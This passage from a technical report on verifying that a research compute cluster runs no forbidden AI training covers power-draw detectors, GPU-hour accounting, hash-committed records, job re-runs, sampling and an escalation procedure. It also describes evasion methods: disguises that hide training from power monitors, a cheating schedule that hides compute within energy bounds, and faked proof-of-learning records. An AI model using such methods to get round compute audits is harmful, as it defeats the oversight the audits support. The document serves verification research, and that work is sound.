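L is the logarithm of the power at a frequency divided by the median power in that frame. A path can follow a drifting cycle, but every move incurs a penalty, so random noise rarely produces a high V. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. This doesn't need special equipment, but many ordinary meters wouldn't meet the requirement. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and nearly as far when each reading was averaged over a full second.

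Of eight kinds of disguise, only varying the amount of work in each training step hid many runs without a loss of speed. Its best form hid 73% of five-minute windows. However, a small test model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues tuned the settings. They have not shown that the increase would be as large for bigger models.

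A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead. They compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run and calculate p, roughly the share that score at least as high. Each window then contributes a factor

e = 1 / (2√p),

and the alarm goes off when the product of all the factors exceeds 1,000. A typical innocent window has p = 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.7. A window that beats all 5,000 simulated ones multiplies it by 35, so two of those in a row would be enough. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at about one in a thousand, however long the auditor watches. Over a day, the test caught 87% of runs with the best disguise. Watching for longer would not help much, because for 25 of the 200 simulated runs the product did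 not tend to grow at all.

The biggest problem for the example cluster is that the method looks only for large training runs. In the simulation, one large job used 90% of the computing power. Four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs used 1.25% each. These small jobs were present even in the traces that counted as free of training, so Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that runs of this size would not trigger it. One node of the example cluster is smaller still, at 0.8% of the total. A building meter might detect a tenant who took over most of the machines, though the scheduler's records would show that anyway, but it can't support a claim that no job trained a model.

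Batteries and other power-smoothing equipment can also remove the signal. Operators of large sites have a legitimate reason to install them, because sudden swings in power can destabilise the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits swings that repeat between 0.1 and 5 times a second to 10 megawatts at a site's grid connection. That limit wouldn't affect the example cluster, whose GPUs draw only about 0.7 megawatts. But the cluster might still use racks with built-in smoothing like *EasyRider*'s, which turns an 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the storage and the machines, or metering the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Real training runs whose power pattern repeats only every ten seconds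 or more would also fall outside the frequencies that the simulated detector searched.

### Choosing a method

The headline figures in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because each study used different jobs and disguises and defined a detection differently.

| Study | Measurement | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguises | What the auditor has to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
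| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings, once a second | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | 98.2% accuracy, disguised jobs included | 43–87% caught | The GPU's readings and the software that collects them |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | One H200, 17 models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with the added rule | Its own probe and physical access |
| Kimpson | Current probe, fitted to permitted work | One H200, one small model | All windows flagged | At least 99.9% of windows flagged; no diluted LoRA | Its own probe and an honest reference recording |
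| Kimpson and colleagues | Building power meter | Simulation only | At least 96% caught in five minutes | 87% caught in a day | Its own meter, with no smoothing between it and the GPUs |

If the auditor trusts the operator and worries only about tenants, the built-in readings are the obvious choice. They cost almost nothing, cover every GPU, and are the only one of the four methods that anyone has tested on multi-GPU nodes.

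An auditor who doesn't trust the operator needs their own probes or meters. Someone has to install and seal these instruments, and make sure that nobody moves them or reroutes power around them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. If only a few nodes had probes, a dishonest operator would train on the others. This much monitoring is probably excessive for a university cluster, but governments checking each other's data centres might accept it.

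### Analysis jobs that look like training

None of the four studies recorded real interpretability work. Their inference jobs mostly answered questions, read prompts, classified images or transcribed speech. Nobody has published detection rates for a cluster where some tenants run attribution methods, others train sparse autoencoders under permits, and others evaluate a model in bulk.

The closest evidence comes from an appendix by Kimpson and colleagues. They simulated several loads that alternate between high and low power without training a model, and tested them on three classifiers that had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference. The classifiers labelled a job that computed gradients but never updated the weights as training in 97 to 100% of traces. They did the same for every trace of a job that ran the full training step and then discarded the update. They also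 labelled every trace of regularly timed inference requests as training. Bulk evaluation could also be mistaken for training, since it often sends a model equal batches one after another.

These are simulations of a building meter, and they modeled the gradient job as a training job with a smaller power swing. The probe might do better on a real GPU because it can detect the dip that an update causes, and an attribution job has no update. This guess is reasonable but untested. The probe can't distinguish an update that the program keeps from one that it discards, and Kimpson's signature check flagged every window of a real run that discarded its updates.

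A classifier can mistake even plain inference for training when the jobs differ from the examples it learned from. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their published recordings and tested it on his own recordings. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged all of the prompt-reading windows as training. The version that hadn't flagged only 2.4% of them, but it missed one of the three runs that hid training beside inference. The comparison isn't quite fair to Gargiulo and Kulp, because Kimpson used different equipment and his refitted classifier was less accurate on their data than they had reported. Still, the results suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on the published accuracy of a downloaded classifier.

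The table gives the likely result for jobs on an analysis cluster. Most entries are predictions based on what the GPU has to do.

| Job | What the GPU does | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | Forward passes | Not flagged | Real measurements |
| Bulk evaluation in regular batches | Forward passes with a steady rhythm | Possible false alarm | Simulation, and one mixed result on prompt reading |
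| Attribution | Forward and backward passes | Probable false alarm | Simulation only |
| Training a sparse autoencoder under a permit | Full training steps on a helper model | Flagged, correctly | None for this kind of model |
| Reinforcement learning | Long generation, then a short update | Caught if measurement is continuous | None |
| Forward-only training | Forward passes and small changes to weights | Probably missed | None |
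| Merging two models | A few seconds of arithmetic or less | Missed | None |

The auditor should measure continuously because reinforcement learning can update the weights during only a small part of each step. In the example described earlier, the weight update took about 10 seconds of a 413-second step, so a single five-second recording at a random moment has less than a 4% chance of overlapping it. Built-in readings taken once a second would cover every update.

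Forward-only training is a more basic problem, because Li and Ding's training steps took almost exactly as long as inference. A classifier might still detect the program's changes to the weights, but for now an operator should assume that it won't.

An operator can reduce the uncertainty by testing a classifier on its own tenants' work. It should give each job a whole node during the test and collect examples of every common kind of analysis. It should train the classifier on jobs from some research groups and test it on jobs from others, because two jobs by the same researcher may share most of their code. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of attribution jobs will set off an alarm, the operator needs to test 59 in a row without an alarm. It should also include some small LoRA jobs as positive controls, including the job that passed all the scheduler's rules.

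If attribution jobs set off the alarm, raising the threshold until they stop would probably make it miss LoRA fine-tuning as well. It would be safer to have tenants declare jobs that compute gradients, as the model clause already requires, and run those jobs in a separate queue. An alarm in the ordinary queue then indicates that a job did something its tenant had not declared. An alarm in the gradient queue carries almost no information, so someone has to read the code or rerun the job to check whether it kept the update.

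## Accounting for all compute and re-running a sample of jobs

Merging and editing weights take almost no computation, but every other way of changing a model uses GPU time, including the forward-only training that GPU readings would probably miss. An operator can therefore try to account for all of that time. If verified analysis jobs account for nearly all the GPU-hours in a month, too few remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this argument non-trivial for most ways of classifying jobs. It is especially hard to make on a research cluster, where a violation can take very few GPU-hours.

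### Adding up the GPU-hours

The auditor first needs the total number of hours in which the GPUs were active. Electricity meters on the servers can supply it, and Baker and colleagues expect many other methods to work too, because a chip-hour is such a coarse unit. It is harder to work out how many of those hours the declared jobs needed. One of their formulas is

accounted GPU-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilisation),

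where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the jobs reached. It ranges from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the type of job, the hardware and the software.

Suppose the meters show that the example cluster's GPUs were active for 600,000 of the month's 737,280 GPU-hours, and the verified jobs add up to 2.07 × 10^23 operations. An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the work was text generation, so the auditor assumes an average utilisation of 10%:

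2.07 × 10^23 / (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.10) ≈ 581,000 GPU-hours.

This accounts for 97% of the active hours if the jobs ran as efficiently as the auditor assumed. They may have run more efficiently, in which case they finished sooner and left more time for other work.

| Utilisation the jobs really reached | GPU-hours they needed | Active GPU-hours left over | What the leftover hours could train |
|---|---|---|---|
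| 10% | 581,000 | 19,000 | The 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, 3 times |
| 11% | 529,000 | 71,000 | The same model, 13 times |
| 12% | 484,000 | 116,000 | The same model, 21 times |
| 15% | 388,000 | 212,000 | Almost all of GPT-3 |
| 20% | 291,000 | 309,000 | GPT-3, with 89,000 GPU-hours to spare |

Even if the jobs accounted for every active hour on paper, the auditor would need to know utilisation to within about 1% of its value to rule out a single from-scratch training run, which takes 5,400 GPU-hours. Ruling out the billion-token tuning job would require much greater precision, because it takes only 34 GPU-hours.

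Baker and colleagues want the auditor to assume a high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient operator cannot hide any hours. But if the auditor assumes 20% and an honest operator's jobs really reached 10%, about half of the active hours will appear unaccounted for. They suggest using the best utilisation that similar jobs are known to achieve, and helping the operator's engineers to reach it. That could work for a company that runs one model all day, but it seems unrealistic for interpretability researchers, whose code is often new and slow.

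A research cluster can partly avoid the problem by accounting for compute job by job. The scheduler already records how long each job held its node, and the auditor can time the job's recorded program on an identical node. If the job held its node for four hours but the program finishes in two, the tenant has to explain the other two hours. The power readings can identify hours when a researcher held a node but left it idle.

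An operator can also overstate the work it has done. It might claim to have run the same evaluation ten times, submit code full of calculations that never ran, or claim that a large model produced answers that a program using less compute could predict. Baker and colleagues propose limiting near-duplicate jobs, inspecting the code, and requiring re-runs to reproduce a model's internal activations as well as its answers. They think the calculations that never ran would be the hardest to detect.

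### Power as a check on the total

Every operation uses energy, so readings from a trusted power meter might set an upper limit on how much computation was done, without any estimate of utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggested this in 2025 and thought it might be possible to model a chip's operations per joule with small errors for a given type of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide by manipulating that ratio.

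A GPU's power draw can be modeled as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power the GPU draws for everything else. The meter measures only P, while the operator can change r through the number format, the clock speed and the values the GPU multiplies (multiplying zeros takes less energy). On an A100, 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. A dishonest operator can run the declared work at the low end of this range, let the auditor allow for the high end, and use the difference to power hidden work.

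The hidden work has to fit within both the spare energy and the spare time. As a share β of the machine's capacity, it can be at most the smaller of

energy limit = h(r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + ΔP₀/(r_hidden × F_max)

time limit = (1 − h)γ.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_hidden is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation, ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the other power, and F_max is the peak speed. The factor γ is 2, because an A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case comes at h = 0.42, where the two limits meet:

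energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 41.2/(0.51 × 312) ≈ 1.16

time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 ≈ 1.16.

So the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's 16-bit capacity over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work is counted in 8-bit operations.

A real schedule may not be able to reach all the extremes in this calculation at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also built a cheating schedule. They matched an honest run on values that take more energy to process with a run that did the same declared work on values that take less, and used the saved energy for hidden 8-bit work. Both runs used the same total energy, and the second hid up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this GPU is between 0.41 and 1.16.

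Extra information lowers the upper limit. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Power, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two language-model blocks that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 |
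| The GPU was in use throughout, so its other power varied less | 0.059 |

An auditor could rarely justify relying on the bottom row today. The second row requires observing the GPU's clock speed independently, which nobody can yet do in practice. Without that, re-running the work leaves the limit near 1. The third row rests on an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit arithmetic unsuitable for training a frontier model. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is 0.66 with a meter and a checked number format, and 0.23 with re-runs at a known clock speed.

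The measurements come from single A100s, and nobody has extended the bound to a whole building. If the figures applied to the example cluster, 0.059 of a month's capacity would be about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, enough for half of a GPT-3-sized run or about 3,200 of the billion-token tuning jobs. Analysis often uses little of a GPU's capacity, which helps somewhat. By the same formula, the upper limit is 0.47 when declared work uses 10% of capacity, and 0.26 for a GPU that is supposedly idle. A power meter is still useful because it can expose a crudely false account. It can't show by itself that an account is true, partly because the bound assumes that the declared work actually ran.

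### Records that the operator can't rewrite

To check whether declared work ran, the auditor needs job records that the operator can't tailor to the audit. A hash commitment fixes the records without revealing them. When a job ends, the operator sends the auditor a hash of the record and keeps the record. If the auditor later asks for the record, the operator must produce a file with that hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches. The operator needs to add random digits to short or predictable records before hashing them, because the auditor could otherwise guess the contents and check the guess against the hash.

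The operator can also link the records in a chain. The commitment after record n is

c(n) = H(c(n − 1), record n),

where H is the hash function. Changing or removing one old record changes every later commitment. If the operator sends the latest value every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of history. The refusal log, changes to the scheduler's rules, storage records and permits can all go into the same chain.

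A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the record may have been false from the start. The operator may also have left out a job, which the chain would not reveal. An auditor can find a missing job only from unexplained compute hours or a separate source such as a network tap.

### Re-running a job

In Shavit's 2023 scheme, the owner has to explain each weight fingerprint that a chip saves by producing a transcript of the training run behind it, and the auditor re-runs parts of that transcript. The same idea applies to analysis jobs:

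1. When a job starts, the operator's system saves the program, its software image, the hash of the model, the input data and the random seed. When the job ends, the system adds a hash of the output and the times.
2. Within the hour, the operator sends the auditor the latest commitment.
3. After the end of the month, the auditor picks a random sample of records. The operator must have no way to predict the choice.
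4. The operator brings those records into a secure room, where the auditor checks them against the commitments.
5. A computer in the room runs each job again, or a random part of it.
6. A program compares the new output with the recorded one, and only the agreed result leaves the room.

Re-running 300 four-hour jobs in full would occupy a node for 50 days, while re-running a random five minutes of each would take 25 hours. Re-running a short segment is easy for inference, because the program can start again from any prompt. A job that builds on its own earlier results has to save its state along the way so that the re-run can start partway through. Interactive sessions are harder still, because the operator has to record every command in order.

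A matching output shows that the recorded program produces the recorded result, but not that the rules allowed the job. If a tenant's program fine-tunes a model, an accurate re-run will fine-tune it again and the outputs will match. So the auditor also has to look at what the program does. The secure room is a good place for this because nobody is waiting for the results. The auditor can hash the weights in memory before and after each part of the job, look for added parameters that accumulate, and use profiling tools that are too slow for daily use, which might take one to four and a half hours to run a five-minute segment. This inspection could catch forward-only training.

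The program may also be deceptive. Baker and colleagues give the example of training code that appears to compute an update but copies finished weights that the operator has hidden in the data. The re-run would match even though the declared training never took place. They suggest requiring code in a standard structure, with separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and replacing the operator's backward pass with a known correct one. Operators may find tricks that these checks miss, and Baker and colleagues describe the current defences as heuristic.

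For training under a permit, Shavit borrows a method called proof of learning, which researchers designed to show who had trained a model. The operator saves a checkpoint every k steps. The auditor starts from one checkpoint W(i), repeats the next k steps on the recorded data to get W′(i + k), and checks that

‖W(i + k) − W′(i + k)‖ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for numerical noise. For a sparse autoencoder that took 576 GPU-hours, repeating five of 100 segments would take about 29. Later researchers managed to fake records that passed the original version of this test. An operator might also join the records of two different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the single segment containing the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend cheap tests on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

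### Why honest re-runs can differ

The same program can give slightly different answers on two runs, because computers round the results of arithmetic. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order may vary between runs. In text generation, a tiny difference can change one word, and everything after it then changes.

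Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and a way to remove each. For example, the operator can save every random seed. The operator can also keep each batch of prompts together, because some models process a prompt differently depending on the others in its batch. Integer arithmetic gives the same result regardless of the order of operations, but using it requires converting the model. Hardware faults are rare enough that repeating a mismatched calculation should usually show whether a fault caused the mismatch.

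Cankaya thinks a job can be repeated exactly with ordinary arithmetic if the operator records the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is in use. With these records, software can imitate the original order of additions, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

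The alternative is to accept small differences, which is simpler and probably good enough when the operator is honest and has no reason to hide data in them. In either case, the operator should test its records by re-running ordinary jobs before the first audit. If 1% of legitimate jobs fail to repeat because of a missing library or an unsaved seed, a sample of 300 will contain about three such failures.

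### Network taps and a room that neither side controls

Re-running a job exposes the tenant's code, data and model to whoever controls the computer it is re-run on. On a university cluster, using a machine without a network connection and an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement may protect them well enough. For governments, Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and keep disconnected from other networks. Scher and Thiergart think such shared infrastructure would be difficult to achieve.

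Cankaya's design is the most complete attempt to do without chips that both sides trust. Its network taps, like the recording devices described earlier, give the auditor only hashes of the traffic between a group of servers and the outside world. A simple glass splitter sends the same hashes to the operator, who recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap hasn't leaked anything else. The operator also writes a manifest to identify the traffic behind the hashes, for example by listing a certain stretch of hashes as the answer to a certain request.

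When the auditor challenges some of the hashes, the operator takes the matching data into a sealed room inside its own building. The room contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each system rebuilds the files, re-runs the work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if the systems agree. A mismatched output or a disagreement between the systems leads to an investigation.

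The re-runs need powerful GPUs, which neither side can fully inspect. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device therefore gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the claimed output, so a compromised GPU can't fake a match. A faulty or malicious system could still leak one bit of information each time it caused a disagreement, so the two sides have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

The taps make it hard to leave a job out of the records if its inputs or results crossed the monitored links, but they give much less evidence about training that stays inside the group of servers. Cankaya proposes to address this by modelling how busy the declared work would have kept the hardware and comparing this with the work's output. Cankaya leaves the details to a later draft, and nobody has built the complete system.

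Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can prove that a particular model produced an output without revealing the weights. Cankaya reports that one system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same GPU would run the pass itself in well under a second, so the method is practical only for small samples. Kimpson and colleagues add that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof may be weak evidence of how much computation took place.

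Storing the evidence also creates a risk, because prompts may contain medical or other private data. Baker and colleagues suggest that large data owners could keep their own copies, or that the auditor could choose a sample from the hashes so that the operator stores only the data for that sample. They estimate that storage would cost around 0.01% as much as running a large model on the same data.

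### How many jobs to check

The formula for random tests of the scheduler also works for job records. If a share f of them is false or describes a forbidden job, n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With f = 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the cluster, so sampling is a small burden for very large operators. Cankaya concludes that sampling becomes useful once an auditor can run hundreds to thousands of checks per audit.

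However, the size of the cluster matters a great deal when the violation is small. If four-hour jobs filled all 128 nodes of the example cluster for 30 days, they would produce 23,040 records. One percent of those records is about 230 jobs, more than the 170 it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. A sample of 300 jobs with no violations therefore can't quite rule out such a run with 95% confidence.

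| Training hidden in declared jobs | Jobs involved | Chance that 300 checks include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6,900 | Practically 100% |
| 8 billion parameters from scratch | 170 | 89% |
| Tuning 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 2 | 2.6% |
| Tuning 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 1 | 1.3% |

To have a 95% chance of including one particular job, the auditor would have to check 95% of the jobs. Even if the sample includes that job, the check might miss the training. If a job spent 100 of its 240 minutes training, a random five-minute segment would overlap the training less than half the time. Sampling also cannot detect work that has no record.

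The auditor can improve the odds of catching a violation by checking suspicious jobs first, such as those that set off a GPU alarm or followed a refusal by the scheduler. A separate random sample is still necessary, because a careful cheat will try not to look suspicious.

A small chance of detection may still deter a tenant or an operator with a lot to lose. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 2.6% chance of detection, that loss has to be about 38 times the gain. A researcher who would lose access to the cluster, and perhaps a job, might well decide that one fine-tuned model isn't worth the risk, particularly if they could rent a GPU elsewhere for a few hours. An operator whose funding depends on the claim has even more reason to be careful.

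A cheat's risk of being caught also grows over time. A tenant who hides one billion-token tuning run a week for a year uses 104 jobs, and monthly samples of 300 jobs would together have about a 74% chance of including at least one of them. Keeping old records adds to the risk, because an auditor can re-examine them later with better software, and a cheat can't know what that software will detect. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could store sensitive data for only a few days, which would lose most of this advantage. For a research cluster, it seems reasonable to keep the programs and settings for several years and delete private inputs much sooner, although the auditor couldn't re-run the jobs that used those inputs after they were deleted.

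## Running the audit and wording its conclusion

At the end of a month, an auditor may have refusal logs, usage totals, GPU readings, storage records and the results of re-run jobs. The funder or regulator who asked for the audit will probably read a page or two, so the auditor has to reduce this evidence to a short opinion. Both sides have to agree beforehand on what happens when some of the evidence doesn't fit.

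### The order of work

| Step | What the operator hands over | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope and period | Draft claim, model clause, permits, list of excluded machines | Unpublished research plans |
| Confirm the inventory | Purchase records, serial numbers, cabling diagram, entry to the machine room | Prices and supplier contracts |
| Collect evidence | Hashes every hour during the period, then scheduler, storage and GPU records | Prompts, code, weights and tenants' names |
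| Run tests | Cooperating tenants' accounts, a secure room for re-runs | Code and data of sampled jobs, which the auditor sees only in that room |
| Investigate alarms | Records of the flagged job, with more at each stage | Everything the current stage doesn't require |
| Write the opinion | Corrections of fact, a signed statement that the records are complete | Everything outside the agreed disclosure |

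The first two steps should happen before the period starts, because the operator can't later commit to records it never kept. The scope should also specify who chooses and pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside audits of leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay.

The operator also shouldn't be able to remove an auditor's staff without giving a reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has had this problem. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors in 2023, which seriously affected the agency's work at the enrichment plants.

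For the inventory, the auditor counts GPUs by serial number at the start and end of the period, with a surprise count in between. If the purchase records list 1,031 GPUs and the racks hold 1,024, the auditor should either see the other seven in a cupboard or be shown a repair receipt for them.

The operator can replace tenants' names with numbers in the evidence. The GPU-hour caps apply to linked groups, so the auditor needs to know that accounts 14 and 22 share a supervisor, but not who the supervisor is.

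The IAEA checks what a state reports against its own inspections and outside information. For outside information, an auditor could use the models and papers that tenants publish, since researchers often thank the cluster that gave them computing time. The auditor can also interview staff and give them a confidential way to report violations. Baker and colleagues consider such measures relatively simple and nearly ready to use, although they don't know how well interviews work against people who lie skilfully.

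### Ninety thousand false flags a day

The GPU classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built mislabeled 3.06% of other work as training. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so on a GPU that does only permitted work

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88 false flags a day,

and the 1,024 GPUs of the example cluster produce about 90,000. Rahman and Tajdari actually started a new window every 15 seconds, which would double both numbers.

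Real training is easy to overlook among so many flags. The billion-token fine-tuning job takes 34 GPU-hours, or about 4,080 windows. At the classifier's overall detection rate of 98.9%, it adds about 4,000 true flags, roughly 4% of that day's total. The smallest tuning run considered earlier, on ten million tokens, adds about 40 true flags.

The rate of false flags on a research cluster could be quite different. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when it had examples from the same GPU models, so it may raise far fewer false flags on familiar jobs. But its examples didn't include interpretability work.

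#### Requiring repeated flags

The auditor can wait for several flags in a row before opening a case. If false flags were independent, requiring two in a row would leave about 2,800 false cases a day, three would leave 85, and five would leave one every 13 days.

Successive windows of the same job aren't independent, because the job does much the same thing in each. In the building-meter simulation described earlier, classifiers labelled at least 97% of traces from a gradient job as training. Even if each window independently had a 97% chance of being flagged, five in a row would all be flagged 86% of the time (0.97^5).

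At the other extreme, all the false flags might come from 3.06% of jobs, each flagged from start to finish. Requiring repeated flags would then remove none of them. But the auditor could group the flags by job, which would leave about 24 cases a day, or 705 among the month's 23,040 four-hour jobs. At half an hour each, these cases would need more than two full-time reviewers. The true workload is probably between one case every two weeks and 24 a day, and only a trial on the cluster's own jobs can narrow that range.

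A rule that requires several flags in a row also misses training done in short bursts. It seems safer to measure what share of the whole job was flagged, since pauses don't reset that figure.

#### Combining signals

Suppose the storage record also flags 2% of honest jobs for saving an unexplained binary file. If the two signals were independent, 0.0306 × 0.02 of honest jobs would trigger both, or about 14 a month.

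Suppose 5% of jobs compute gradients. The GPU classifier flags half of these jobs, and the storage record flags 30% of them, because attribution results are often large binary files. The overall flag rates are still 3.06% and 2%, but about 173 honest jobs a month now trigger both signals, 12 times as many as before, and nearly all of them compute gradients.

The auditor should therefore combine signals that tend to be wrong for different reasons. The GPU's own power reading and a meter on the rack measure the same electricity, so a legitimate job that looks like training on one will usually look like training on the other.

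Requiring two signals also misses some real violations. If each signal independently catches 90% of training jobs, only 81% of jobs will trigger both, and a tenant who never saves the model won't trigger the storage signal. A second signal is better for deciding which cases to investigate first than for dismissing the rest.

The threshold for a single flag can also vary. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator could set it low to catch every run, while a cloud provider could set it higher to avoid flagging customers' legitimate work. An auditor could use both, opening cases at the higher threshold and using the lower one to choose extra jobs to re-run.

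### Fault, honest job or cheating

An auditor can't tell from an alarm or a failed re-run alone what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If the auditor treats every software bug as a deliberate violation, the agreement soon collapses. Cankaya cites the confident but wrong assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

The possible causes tend to leave different patterns:

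| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Unrelated tenants on one node, or every node after a software update | Repeat the job on another node |
| Unusual honest job | The alarm returns whenever the same program runs | Read the program |
| Cheating | The recorded program doesn't explain the activity, or part of the record is missing | Re-run the job and compare its output and duration |

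A careful cheat will try to produce the first pattern, for example by losing a record now and then. Counting each tenant's failures helps to detect this. If 1% of honest jobs fail to repeat, and they fail independently, the chance that four or more of an honest tenant's 20 sampled jobs fail is about one in 23,000. But all 20 jobs may depend on the same missing library, and then four failures are hardly more suspicious than one.

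Nuclear safeguards agreements cover the diversion of material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors can report a loss without proving that anyone built a bomb. A no-training agreement could treat GPU time the same way. If a node was busy for three hours and nobody could explain why, the auditor would report three unexplained hours without having to determine whether anyone had trained a model.

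#### An agreed escalation

Cankaya wants the agreed escalation to end reliably in a finding of error or malice, but leaves the details open. For a research cluster, it might look like this:

| Stage | What the auditor sees | Time limit | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log query | Scheduler entry, declaration, permit, GPU readings, file sizes | 1 working day | The records don't explain the alarm |
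| Code access | The saved program and settings, plus the tenant's answers | 5 working days | The program could have changed a model |
| Re-execution | The job's output, duration and weight hashes on a second run | 10 working days | Something doesn't match |
| Wider inspection | The tenant's other jobs, the node's disks, interviews | 20 working days | None; the auditor reports a violation or an unresolved case |

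Each time limit runs from the start of its stage. When an alarm opens a case, the system should immediately stop automatic deletion of the job's records. It should also hold the job's exports until the case closes.

If the operator misses a deadline, the case moves up a stage, though one extension seems fair in case someone falls ill. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Making refusal a violation suits a cluster better, because a tenant might have ordinary reasons for guarding unpublished code, and the auditor can report the refusal without guessing what the code did.

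Some cases will remain unexplained. The auditor should list them as unresolved and give the largest training run that would fit in the unexplained time, so that readers can tell a ten-minute gap in the records from a week-long one.

### One alarm from start to finish

The following case is invented. At 22:10 on 6 April, a tenant starts an attribution job on node 57. The job estimates how much each neuron in a registered 8-billion-parameter model contributes to answers on 100 types of question. The tenant has declared the backward passes, as the model clause requires, and the job runs in the gradient queue.

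The job ends at 01:50. The classifier has flagged 3,414 of the job's 3,520 windows, which is normal for this queue. The operator and auditor have agreed to open a case on this queue only if the job also saves an unexplained binary file larger than 5 MB, about the size of the smallest adapter. This job has saved an unexplained binary file of 92 MB, close to the 84 MB of a typical adapter.

On 7 April, the operator answers the log query. The job used an approved image and a registered model, and it made no connection to another node. The tenant explains that the file holds one score for each of the model's 458,752 neurons on each type of question. At two bytes a score, that comes to 92 MB, which matches the file's size. An adapter padded to the same length would also match, so the case moves to code access.

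On 12 April, the auditor reads the program in the secure room and finds a command that updates the weights. The tenant had copied the program from an older training script and turned the update off in a settings file. The saved settings match the hash that the operator sent on the night of the job, so nobody has edited them since. But another part of the program could have turned the update back on, and the auditor can't rule that out by reading the code.

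The auditor re-runs the whole job overnight on 15 April. The weights in memory have the same hash before and after, there are no added parameters, and all 100 sets of scores match the saved file to within rounding. The re-run takes 3 hours 38 minutes, two minutes less than the original. On eight GPUs, that difference is 16 GPU-minutes, less than the 20 GPU-minutes that the ten-million-token tuning run needs.

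The auditor closes the case on 16 April, concluding that the job was legitimate. The tenant deletes the unused command, and the operator adds the job's readings to the classifier's examples of permitted work, which should make the next attribution job less likely to raise an alarm.

The re-run used 29 GPU-hours. At the same rate, re-running 705 flagged jobs would take about 2.8% of the cluster's monthly GPU-hours. That is practical, but reading 705 programs is not, so auditors have to settle the great majority of cases with the log query.

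### Three possible opinions

The auditor can give an opinion on the operator's controls, on the search for training, or on the largest training run that could have taken place.

| Opinion | Evidence it needs | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Controls were in place | History of the scheduler's settings, refusal log, test violations, inventory | Training that obeyed the scheduler's rules |
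| No evidence of training was found | All of that, plus GPU measurements, a storage search, closed cases and a sample of re-runs | Training that these methods miss |
| Training above a stated size is ruled out | Complete inventory, every GPU-hour assigned to a linked group, usage records the auditor can trust | Any smaller run |

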